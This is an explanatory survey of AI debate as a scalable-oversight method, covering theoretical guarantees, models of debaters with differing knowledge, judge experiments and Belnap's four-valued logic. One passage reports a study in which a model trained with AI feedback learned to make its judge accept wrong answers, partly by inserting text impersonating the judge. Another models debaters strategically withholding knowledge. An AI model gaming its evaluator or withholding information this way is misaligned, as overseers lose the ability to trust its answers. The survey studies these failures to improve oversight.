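With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 repetitions catch it with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything at the bottom of the tree would take 970,299 judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats the judge as a black box, using only the judge's answers and not how the judge reaches them, because any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions.

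This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, if she can find a decomposition that is stable enough and answer all its sub-claims correctly. If her answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. However, Alice can't defend a true claim if every argument for it is too sensitive. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgments deserves suspicion.

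These results assume that the judge answers the last question correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn from the judge's verdicts. It finds that in some cases, the debaters need to make no more than m mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts can force them to make on the order of m × k mistakes.

### What the debaters must have seen

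*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formally models debate as a game with a randomly drawn world w, which both debaters see before they answer. After the arguments, the judge performs one experiment to learn something about w. In an extension of the model, debater 1 sees only an observation I₁(w) and debater 2 sees only I₂(w), so they have different information before either of them says anything.

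The paper's simplest positive result is for debates in which both debaters see everything. In a "feature debate", the world is a list of features, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. If each debater can make N arguments and the answer depends on at most N features, optimal play leads to the truth. The proof is that either debater can reveal every relevant feature without the other's help, so neither can keep the judge from the right answer.

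That proof fails if the debaters have seen different features. Suppose someone can restore a database only if the backup file exists and is intact, and the judge initially gives each condition an independent 50% chance. Both conditions are true, but A knows only that the file exists, and B knows only that it is intact. B has answered that the database can't be restored. Once A reveals that the file exists, the judge gives a successful restoration a 50% chance. B could raise this to 100% by revealing that the file is intact, but would then lose, so B reveals something irrelevant. If A had seen both features, A would have revealed both.

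Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis because an opponent can point out a lie and the judge can then test it. This reasoning also depends on what the opponent has seen. The table compares what each guarantee requires.

| Type of debate | Guarantee | What the debaters must know |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | Optimal play answers any question in PSPACE | Bob can tell which of Alice's claims is false |
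| Debate with cross-examination | Optimal play answers any question in NEXP | Each debater knows everything the other knows |
| Prover-estimator debate | Honest answers to most questions, if the arguments are stable | Alice can't identify flaws that Bob can't |
| Sensitive debate | An honest Alice wins; a wrong one loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ | Alice can answer every sub-claim; Bob needs to know only how the sub-claims support the conclusion |
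| Feature debate | Optimal play leads to the truth if the answer depends on at most N features | Each debater has seen every relevant feature |

For prover-estimator debate, the requirement follows from the argument about indistinguishable claims. If Alice had a private record showing which of the 100 sub-claims was false, she would know the other 99 were true. Bob's estimates would then no longer be the best anyone could make, and Alice could exploit the difference.

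Sensitive debate requires the least from Bob. In Li and colleagues' model, both debaters can consult the judge's answers, but the proof that Alice risks being caught when she is wrong doesn't rely on Bob's access. Bob could draw a false claim about the scheduler log from Alice without seeing the log himself, and a judge who opened it would find the error. An opponent's ignorance therefore doesn't protect a dishonest debater as long as the judge can check the records.

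An honest debater can still lose because of missing facts. Suppose A is right that the backup succeeded, but one sub-claim concerns B's storage listing, which A has never seen. If A gets that sub-claim wrong and B draws it, A loses. The judge then knows that one of A's claims was false, but has to find out what A had seen to tell whether A lied, reasoned badly or lacked the listing.

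## Debaters that know different things

Most of the guarantees for debate weaken when one debater knows something the other doesn't. In Young's model, debate's value comes from these differences. That value is how much better an answer the two debaters can reach together than the better of them could reach alone.

The alternative to debate in the model is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge scores a single model's answers, usually by applying a written set of principles, and the model learns from those scores. RLAIF needs only one model, so debate has to improve the answer enough to justify using a second one.

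### Knowledge as a subspace

Young represents every possible answer as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Training gives a model a limited set of directions, and the model can produce any arrow that combines them. These combinations form a subspace, which is a line through the origin for one direction and a plane for two.

Another arrow, w, has length 1 and represents what the judge wants. An answer scores higher the further it points along w. If answers also have length 1, a model's best answer points along the projection of w onto the model's subspace, and its score is the length of that projection. The score is 1 if the model can represent exactly what the judge wants, and 0 if the model's knowledge has no bearing on it.

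Pooling the two subspaces gives their sum, the set of all arrows made by adding one of A's arrows to one of B's. Suppose A's arrows point only east or west and B's only north or south, so their sum is the whole plane. If w points northeast, each model scores 0.71 alone, and together they score 1.

Let K be the better model's score alone, and let η (eta) be the length of the part of w that only the other model's knowledge can supply. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the pooled score is √(K² + η²). The debate advantage is what pooling adds to the better model's score:

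√(K² + η²) − K

With K = 0.6 and η = 0.2, the advantage is only about 0.03. Tripling the private knowledge to η = 0.6 raises the advantage to about 0.25, nearly eight times as much. When η is much smaller than K, the advantage is roughly η²/(2K), so a little private knowledge hardly matters. Young calls the change from this quadratic growth to roughly linear growth a phase transition, although the curve bends smoothly. Because w has length 1, K² + η² can't exceed 1, so a model that scores 0.6 alone can gain at most 0.4.

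Each additional debater adds less than the one before. If four models have entirely different information and each scores 0.5 alone, two of them together score 0.71, three score 0.87 and all four score 1. The gains are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, so at some point adding another debater is no longer worthwhile.

### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model have the same subspace, so combining their subspaces adds nothing new, and both η and the advantage are 0. In Young's model, running both debaters on the same weights, as Irving and colleagues suggested, therefore removes the reason for having a debate, because RLAIF would reach the same score.

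The result is about what models learned in training. In the backup question, A and B could be copies of one model and still have different logs. Pooling the logs would help, so the zero result applies only if the copies have the same evidence or if the definition of a subspace excludes what is in the prompt.

It also requires a perfect judge. Young acknowledges that real judges make mistakes but argues that this doesn't matter when the debaters share their knowledge, because debate and RLAIF then produce the same result. An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests otherwise. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. With RLAIF, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell after an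 early peak. With debate, the same weights were also used for a critic that attacked each solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for RLAIF, and held up as training continued.

The two players had the same weights and saw the same problem, so the gain can't have come from pooling different knowledge. The critic helped the judge notice errors that a perfect judge would have noticed unaided. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it wrote so much that it won almost every time.

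Other experiments tie the gain from debate to the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Three of five model pairings met both conditions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges who began with less confidence gained more from the debate.

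### Who holds the valuable knowledge

Young distinguishes three regimes: shared knowledge, where both models know what matters; one-sided knowledge, where only one does; and compositional knowledge, where each knows part of it. The paper defines the advantage by comparing the pooled score with the better model's score. With shared knowledge, the advantage is zero. By this definition it is also zero in the one-sided regime, although Young states that it is positive there. If B knows everything relevant that A knows, and more, B alone can reach the pooled score, so the two scores are the same. The example meant to illustrate this regime actually gives each model half of what the judge wants. Each scores 0.71 alone and the two together score 1, like the models that point east and north.

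Debate could still be useful when only one model knows the answer, because the overseer may not know which one to ask. If A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.85, choosing one at random gives 0.725 on average, while a debate that always led the overseer to B's answer would give 0.85. A formula that uses the better model's score as its baseline misses this benefit.

The formula assumes linear scoring, which the compositional example does not use. In the example, an answer's score is the smaller of two quantities, one that only A can supply and one that only B can, so each model scores 0 alone. The earlier question about restoring a database has this form, because the file must exist and be intact. If B can see A's proposal and add to it, their answer can score 0.71. This shows that some forms of debate can combine private knowledge, but here B improves A's answer instead of attacking it.

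### When competition prevents pooling

Would competing debaters cooperate like this? Young models the choice as a game in which each debater either contributes its best private knowledge or plays strategically. If both contribute, the answer scores R. Without coordination, the best they can get is a safe score, P. The debaters care about the score, but strategic play also earns them a bonus, λ (lambda). Strategic play therefore pays if P + λ is greater than R, which makes the threshold

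λ* = R − P

Suppose two debaters each score 0.60 alone and 0.85 together. If the safe score is what either could get alone, the threshold for the bonus is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. With a bonus of 0.20, a debater gets 0.80 by playing strategically and 0.85 by contributing, so it does better to contribute. With a bonus of 0.30, playing strategically gives it 0.90, so both debaters hold back and the judge gets an answer that scores 0.60.

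In this example, the threshold equals the debate advantage, so if the advantage were only 0.03, any bonus above 0.03 would eliminate it. When debaters have less to gain from pooling their information, a weaker incentive is enough to stop them.

A debater earns the bonus for playing strategically, whether or not it wins, and both can earn it at once. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, only one debater can win, and neither benefits from a better joint answer. Whether withholding information helps a debater win that game depends on how the judge treats it, which economists study as disclosure. Young relies on this in the example where each model has half the answer. A debater that withheld its half would lose to the other's argument, so both reveal what they know and the judge combines it. The proof describes this incentive in words but doesn't specify the payoffs. Competition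 is therefore less of a threat when the judge can assemble the answer from separate arguments than when the debaters have to assemble it themselves.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* offers some support for making debate less competitive. Its models work together to find the source of their disagreement, examine the evidence and try to agree. Non-expert judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method, against 49.2% with standard debate. The method changes the models' instructions as well as their incentives, so the comparison can't be used to locate a threshold like λ*.

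### Withholding over several rounds

Young also lets debaters share knowledge during the debate. In each round, one debater reveals one direction from its private knowledge and the other absorbs it. A cooperative debater with m private directions transfers everything of value in at most m rounds. With ten directions of equal value, half of η² remains after five rounds, so an η of 0.6 falls to about 0.42. If only three of the ten matter, three rounds are enough. Young expects short debates to suffice for models fine-tuned from the same base, since these probably differ in few directions.

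A debater that wants to hold back can reveal less useful directions first. Let γ be the value of what it reveals as a fraction of the most valuable thing it could have revealed. Transferring m directions then takes on the order of m/γ rounds. With ten directions and a γ of 0.25, that is about 40 rounds instead of ten. If γ is always 0, the other side learns nothing useful however long the debate runs. Young connects the two results by suggesting that γ stays near 1 while the bonus is below λ* and drops towards 0 above it.

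These round counts depend on what a debater may reveal in a turn. A subspace contains every combination of its directions, so a cooperative debater could reveal the one valuable combination immediately, much as one sentence can summarise ten log entries. A debater with ten directions can withhold the valuable one forever if it may repeat itself, but if every turn had to reveal something new, it would run out of worthless directions after nine turns. Real debaters won't run out of irrelevant facts, so a rule against repetition wouldn't stop them from stalling.

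### Does the advantage grow with the angle?

The angle between two subspaces is 0° if they are identical and 90° if they have nothing in common. Young works out a special case in which all the angles are equal and w points equally towards each model's matching directions. In that case, η = K × tan(θ/2), where θ is the angle. According to the paper, the advantage "grows without bound" as the angle approaches 90°.

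Models that know completely different things never reach the regime in which private knowledge far outweighs what the better model knows. Their subspaces are at 90°, the largest possible angle, where tan(θ/2) is only 1 and η is the weaker model's own score, so η can't be larger than K. For a K of 0.6, the advantage is about 0.05 at 45° and 0.25 at 90°. The most that any two models can gain at 90° is 0.29, when each scores 0.71 alone.

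The claim that similar models gain almost nothing can also fail when their scores differ slightly. Suppose A's subspace is a line, B's is another line one degree away, and both score 0.60. The advantage is about 0.00002. Now suppose w lies in the plane through the two lines, on A's side, so that B scores 0.59 while A still scores 0.60. Any two different lines span a plane, so the pooled score is 1 and the advantage rises to 0.40.

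To reach w, the models would have to take about 46 times A's arrow and subtract about 46 times B's, which nearly cancels it. No real debate works like this, and a tiny error in either arrow would ruin the result, but the sum of two subspaces includes such combinations. Two training runs on the same data would probably differ by some small angle, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that their advantage is near zero.

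To measure the angles, an experimenter would first need to place both models' answers in a common space. Young notes that methods for aligning different models introduce their own errors, and that assuming a common space is most natural for models fine-tuned from the same base. The experimenter would also need to know w, which is hard to get for the tasks where people need help with oversight.

### Why pooled subspaces never conflict

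Any two subspaces have a sum, so pooling always succeeds in this model. When two sets of possible worlds conflict, their intersection is empty, but sums of subspaces have no equivalent sign of conflict.

A subspace also can't distinguish yes from no, because if it contains an arrow, it contains the opposite arrow too. Suppose one arrow means there is a new file in the old folder, and the opposite arrow means there isn't. In version 2 of the backup question, A and B read the same listing and give opposite reports. Each debater's subspace contains both arrows, so the angle between the subspaces is zero. Under the formula, A and B count as copies with nothing to debate, even though one of them is wrong.

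A set of linear equations would capture contradictions better than a subspace does. If A holds that x = 1 and B holds that x = 0, the combined equations have no solution, which shows the conflict. A subspace in effect keeps the x and discards the numbers, so it describes which questions a model can address but not its answers.

Versions 1 and 3 also look the same in this geometry. In both, A contributes what the scheduler log covers and B contributes what the listing covers, and the sum includes both. An overseer could infer from a large η that the two systems have a lot to gain from sharing what they know, but not whether they would still disagree after sharing it.

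### What happens when real models pool

In Young's model, adding a debater can never make the answer worse, because w's projection onto a larger subspace is never shorter. But real models also pass on their mistakes. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, tested panels of three models in the kind of cooperative discussion that Choi and colleagues studied. In one test, a Qwen model joined two Gemma models that were about 11 percentage points more accurate. Compared with Gemma models in an all-Gemma panel, these two corrected 9.7 points more of their wrong answers but also abandoned 9.3 points more of their right ones. Their accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

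Experiments with different models are still fairly rare in debate oversight. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* observes that debaters in much of the empirical work have differed only in who speaks first. Studies of cooperative discussion give more evidence. In *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure what a message adds by how much information it gives the recipient beyond what an earlier message gave. They prove that getting the second message from a different model, instead of a copy of the first model, increases the total information if the different model's message adds more, but using a different model isn't enough by itself.

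Their experiments fit this. A small Qwen model that discussed mathematics problems with a copy of itself improved its accuracy from 36.9% to 39.8% by the fifth round. With a stronger Qwen model as its partner, it improved from 38.8% to 54.8%. But the weaker model may have adopted the stronger one's answers rather than combined two partial solutions.

Nilayam and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Qwen models gained 7.9 points after one exchange with a partner that was 9 points more accurate. With a partner that was 21.5 points more accurate, they gained 16.9 points. In five settings where the researchers could compare the whole panel with its members, the majority's best accuracy never exceeded that of the influential member. At least one member often had the right answer when the majority didn't, and choosing perfectly among the members would have added 4.7 to 23 points.

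Young describes the debate advantage as an upper bound that real debaters may not reach, and these panels did much worse than their members' answers allowed. When the partner was the more accurate model, five rounds of discussion also used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as asking that partner once.

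## What experiments show about judges

Most debate experiments measure how often the judge picks the right answer. A judge can do that well without knowing why the debaters disagree, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether a judge could tell a contradiction from a difference in information. The experiments do show how judges treat evidence they can't see and claims they could check.

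### Stories the judge could not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, two people read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and defended opposite answers to a hard question about it. The judge, who had not read the story, saw their arguments and up to 250 characters of quotation from each debater per turn. Software marked the quotations as genuine. Most of the 19 participants were student debaters at New York University.

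The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. The score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who is 80% sure, and right to be, expects about −0.72 before the penalty. At 90% the expected score is about −0.47, so moving from 80% to 90% is worth the cost of five more rounds. Judges often stopped too soon all the same. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round, before either debater had answered the other.

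*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection. Language models debated, and both people and models judged. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies. In consultancy, a single expert defends the wrong answer half the time.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
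| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, but worse when a lone consultant was more persuasive. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap between judges without access to the story and those with it.

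*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* widened the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each. On the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, every judge model except the weakest did better with debate than unaided, and all of them did better reading the article than with debate. On text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped a little or not at all when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters, and did harm when the judge and debaters were the same model.

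In all these experiments both debaters had the same text, so the experiments tested the judge gap and not the debater gap. In the study with human debaters, consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet their judges were wrong more often. The researchers suggest that a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it, even without a quotation to support it. That explanation depends on the opponent having read the story. If the opponent had read only the first half, a false claim about the ending would also have gone unrefuted, and the judge would have given it the same credit.

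The quotation software has a similar limit. It can confirm that a sentence is in the story, but not that the story never mentions something. In version 3 of the backup question, B's case depends on a file being absent from a listing, which B could not prove by quoting lines from the listing.

The study also classified the reasons for wrong verdicts, of which there were about 24. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 17% the judge had misread the question, and in 8% the question depended on slight differences in meaning. These last two categories cover only a handful of debates, but more evidence from the story would not necessarily have helped with them.

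Judges usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. Sometimes the "lie" came from an honest debater who had misread the story. Honest mistakes would be more common if the debaters had different records, since each could say something false in good faith, and a judge with this habit would decide against a debater for making one.

### Judges who could already know the answer

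In an October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, with no text hidden from anyone. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The table gives the results for people and some of the models. In this comparison, the models had no instructions about what to believe.

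| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard from a single consultant instead of a debate did not improve. Debate corrected many mistaken judges, but it did not make people reliable. The 57.6% figure comes from only about 90 people, a group too small for that result to be clearly better than chance.

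In another test, the researchers instructed model judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was assigned the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was assigned the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may simply have been following their instructions, which told them to adopt the belief but revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons.

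The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change what they already believe. This would explain why model judges gained so much in the hidden-text experiments and so little here.

Adding more judges did not reliably solve the problem. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges who held the right answer against a majority gave it up in 16.5% of cases, while those who held the wrong answer against a majority gave it up in 8.6%. In panels of seven judges from different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. The judges in these mixed panels also had different personas, which may explain part of the difference. When a panel of identical judges comes to agree, some of them may have given up the right answer.

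The debaters in this study had to argue in line with an assigned general position, because the researchers expected that they might otherwise use ambiguous wording to move towards the same view. Without this rule, some debates might have ended with both sides saying the same thing in different words. The experiment needed the debaters to stay opposed, but a judge trying to classify disagreements would want to see that happen.

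### Checking a critic's claim or taking its word

A judge who has the evidence can still fail to look at it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge saw a problem and a proposed answer, and a critic said whether the answer was right and why. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. Debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge.

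The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see whether judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. The table shows how often they had done so, and how much debate improved the score over hearing the proposer alone.

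| Debater and judge | Checked, proposer alone | Checked, debate | Checked, critic's opening only | Change in score from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 99% | 98% | 97% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 88% | 91% | 100% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 100% | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 82% | 31% | 16% | +1.4 |
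| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 67% | 53% | 25% | −0.2 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The two judges in the bottom rows seem to have relied on a critic instead of using it as a prompt to check for themselves.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same team's shorter account, describes one case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total s. It rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. With a critic, the judge worked out the correct minimum for itself and tried three nodes with a total of 3. The program accepted this input even though the minimum for three nodes is 5, and the judge changed its verdict.

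In the other case, the program failed when the input n was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that looked like verification but credited the program with a special rule for n = 0 that it did not contain. The judge dismissed the critic's correct objection with high confidence, although one look at the code would have confirmed it.

The evidence suggests but doesn't establish that checking made the difference. There were only five pairings, and the rates for the programming tasks come from samples of about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict. In both pairings where debate failed, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge who already knew as much as the critic would gain nothing from it, with or without checking its claims. The study therefore can't show whether debate failed because the judge checked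 too little or because the critic had too little to add.

Good checking habits would help judges less if the debaters had different evidence. The programming judge could check the critic's claim because the code was in the transcript, but a judge who can't see a log can't check a description of it.

In the three successful pairings, removing every speech after the openings left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. This finding also may not carry over to debaters who start with different information, because these debaters had all the evidence when they began. If A first mentions the new backup folder in its opening, B can't withdraw its mistaken inference until a later turn, so a judge who read only the openings would see a disagreement that was about to end.

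### When factual questions made judges worse

A small experiment published on a forum in 2026 found that letting judges do a little fact-checking made them worse at judging.

The experimenter used a language model to write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, covering their politics, history and unresolved problems. Each of 106 questions required several facts from one description and had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, producing 318 transcripts. One copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the wrong one. Each made one statement per round for three rounds, and both could read the full description.

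The judge could not see the description. It was either another copy of the 70B model or a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. After reading the transcript, it could put a few questions to an oracle, a further copy of the 70B model that had the description. The judge was supposed to ask whether the text supported an assertion from the debate. The oracle was supposed to reply "yes" if it did, "no" if the text contradicted the assertion, and "not addressed" if it did neither.

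The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The 70B judge made 6 mistakes in 318 debates when it couldn't ask questions and 30 when it could ask two. The transcripts were the same, so the debaters' arguments can't explain the increase. The 8B judge also did worse, but it made only nine more mistakes with one question than with none, which could be chance. There were no mistakes with 20 questions, but that result comes from just 39 debates. If the true error rate were still 5.3%, a sample that small would have about a 12% chance of containing no mistakes.

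The experimenter then read debates that a judge had got right without questions and wrong with them. Two kinds of failure stood out.

About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes began when it asked about a true, or roughly true, statement by the honest debater and the oracle indicated that the statement was false. In the published example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone disputed it. The oracle replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed".

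The answer "no" to the judge's question was literally correct, because the text did not state that the payment was undisputed. But the judge needed to know whether the text contradicted the honest debater, and it didn't. Because of how the question was worded, a lack of evidence could be mistaken for evidence against the claim. B makes a similar mistake in version 1 of the backup question, when it infers that there is no backup anywhere because a file is missing from the old folder.

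The judge also gave the reply far too much weight. Without any questions, it had been right in 312 of 318 debates, odds of 52 to 1. If its confidence had matched that record, a single "no" should have changed its verdict only if the oracle was more than 52 times as likely to say "no" when the debater was dishonest as when the debater was honest. An oracle that sometimes says "no" when the text doesn't contain the answer is much less informative than that.

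In the other failure, which accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes, the judge asked about something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. One debate was about whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to a rival's. The dishonest debater emphasised that the rival still controlled certain mountain passes. If the oracle confirmed this, the judge would know more about the passes, but the honest debater could accept this and still be right about the economy.

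In that debate, the main fact against the dishonest side was that the state's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output. The dishonest side didn't deny this but called it misleading because it left out the costs of the new technology. Both sides had the same text and disagreed about what its facts showed, so looking something up couldn't have settled the dispute. A judge trying to classify the dispute might have learned more by asking each debater which of the other's facts it accepted.

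The experiment was limited to three invented worlds and one family of models that was already old in 2026, and the experimenter ran out of money for computing before testing a better oracle. The 70B judge picked the right answer 98% of the time without any questions or knowledge of the world, so it may have been responding to style. In the blockade example, the correct answer contained a date and a percentage, while the wrong answer contained neither. Checking may help more in debates where the truth is harder to guess from the transcript.

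### Recording silence and conflict separately

The oracle's error was to report silence as contradiction. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap devised a logic that keeps them apart. He had in mind a computer that answers questions using information from several people, any of whom might be wrong. For each claim, the computer records one of four values:

- **True**, if at least one source supports the claim and none contradicts it.
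- **False**, if at least one source contradicts the claim and none supports it.
- **Neither**, if every source is silent.
- **Both**, if one source supports the claim and another contradicts it.

The values describe the evidence that has reached the computer. A claim with the value "true" can be false in reality if its only source is mistaken.

The computer pools two sources by keeping everything that either contributes. A source with no information about a claim doesn't change its value, so if A's log supports the claim and B's listing doesn't bear on it, the value stays "true". It becomes "both" only if B's listing contradicts the claim. The table applies this rule to the backup question and the Directorate's penalty.

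| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: the new folder has a new file | A's log | none | true |
| Version 1: the old folder has a new file | none | B's listing | false |
| Version 2: the listing includes a new file | A's report | B's report | both |
| Version 3: the old folder has a new file | A's log | B's listing | both |
| The Directorate paid the penalty | the text | none | true |
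| Nobody disputed the penalty | none | none | neither |

No claim in version 1 has the value "both", because the log and the listing are about different folders. A judge would hope to see this pattern when a disagreement comes only from differing information.

Belnap also gave rules for combining claims. Evidence for both P and Q counts as evidence for "P and Q", and evidence against either one counts as evidence against "P and Q". The claim that the Directorate paid without dispute joins a "true" claim to a "neither" claim. There is no evidence for or against the combined claim, so the oracle should have replied "neither".

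These rules keep a contradiction from spreading to every other statement, unlike the standard definition of distributed belief. In Belnap's logic, the claim that the file is in version 3 has the value "both", and so does the claim that the file is missing. An unrelated claim, such as that the database has been deleted, keeps the value its own evidence gives it. The judge can therefore keep using the rest of the record while somebody looks into the file.

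Combined values can hide a conflict, though. Suppose that in version 3 someone claims that the old folder has a new file and that the file is intact. The first part is "both", because A's log supports it and the listing, which shows no file, contradicts it. The second part is "neither", because there is no evidence about whether the file is intact. The whole claim is therefore "false", since there is evidence against its first part and none for its second. A judge should keep the value of each part as well as the combined value.

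The judge also can't tell version 2 from version 3 by the four values alone. Each contains a claim with the value "both", but in version 2 somebody has misreported a listing and in version 3 one of two records is faulty. To tell them apart, the judge needs provenance, a record of where each claim came from and who had access to that source. The values also depend on what the judge enters. If the judge enters only the claim "the backup succeeded" and counts each debater's answer as evidence, the claim gets the value "both" in all three versions.

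Adding "not addressed" to the permitted replies didn't prevent the oracle's mistake. A judge could instead ask two questions about each claim: whether the text supports it and whether the text contradicts it. For the undisputed payment, the literal answer to both is no, so even an oracle that takes questions very literally could give the right result, "neither". The forum experiment didn't test this, so we don't know whether it would have helped the 70B judge.

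### Naming the kind of conflict between documents

Researchers have tested whether models can classify disagreements between documents, which is closer to the skill a debate judge would need. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with an average of about nine web search results each. Two annotators with linguistic training used five categories to label how the results for each question were related. They settled their differences by discussion, and a third annotator reviewed the outcome.

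| Category | Questions | Example | How a system should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Pages give the date the Titanic sailed with more or less detail | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 | Studies and advice differ on fasting with diabetes | Describe the debate neutrally |
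| Outdated information | 62 | Pages give different totals for countries with same-sex marriage | Prefer the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | One page has the wrong release date for a television series | Ignore the false page |

The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. This is much the same as asking whether the claims are consistent when everyone's information is combined.

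In one study, short extracts could seem to conflict even when the full documents didn't. For a question about when Toyota "first came", search snippets gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of the first cars. A debate judge who sees only selected quotations could be misled in the same way.

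Five models used the search results to assign each question a category. Their accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that always answered "no conflict" would have scored 35%, so the models could distinguish the categories to some extent, but each mislabelled at least a third of the questions. Newer models may do better.

Cattan and colleagues then measured how the label affected the models' answers. With no mention of categories, models responded appropriately 59% to 68% of the time. Giving them the annotators' label raised the rate by 24 points on average, to between 88% and 91%. Having them predict the label before answering raised it by 9 points. Knowing the kind of conflict therefore helped a lot, but models often couldn't identify it themselves.

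Labels helped most on questions with conflicting opinions. Without a label, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a mode that reasons before answering, responded appropriately to only 36% of these questions. When it failed, it usually gave only one side or heavily favoured one. Its score rose to 73% with its own predicted label and to 88% with the annotators' label. On questions without any conflict, predicting a label lowered its score slightly, from 78% to 75%.

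The label did little to improve factual accuracy. On questions with a single correct answer, the models' responses included that answer about 90% of the time with or without the label. That measure is lenient, because a response that gives both the right date and a wrong one still counts. The label mainly changed whether a model presented the wrong date as a serious alternative.

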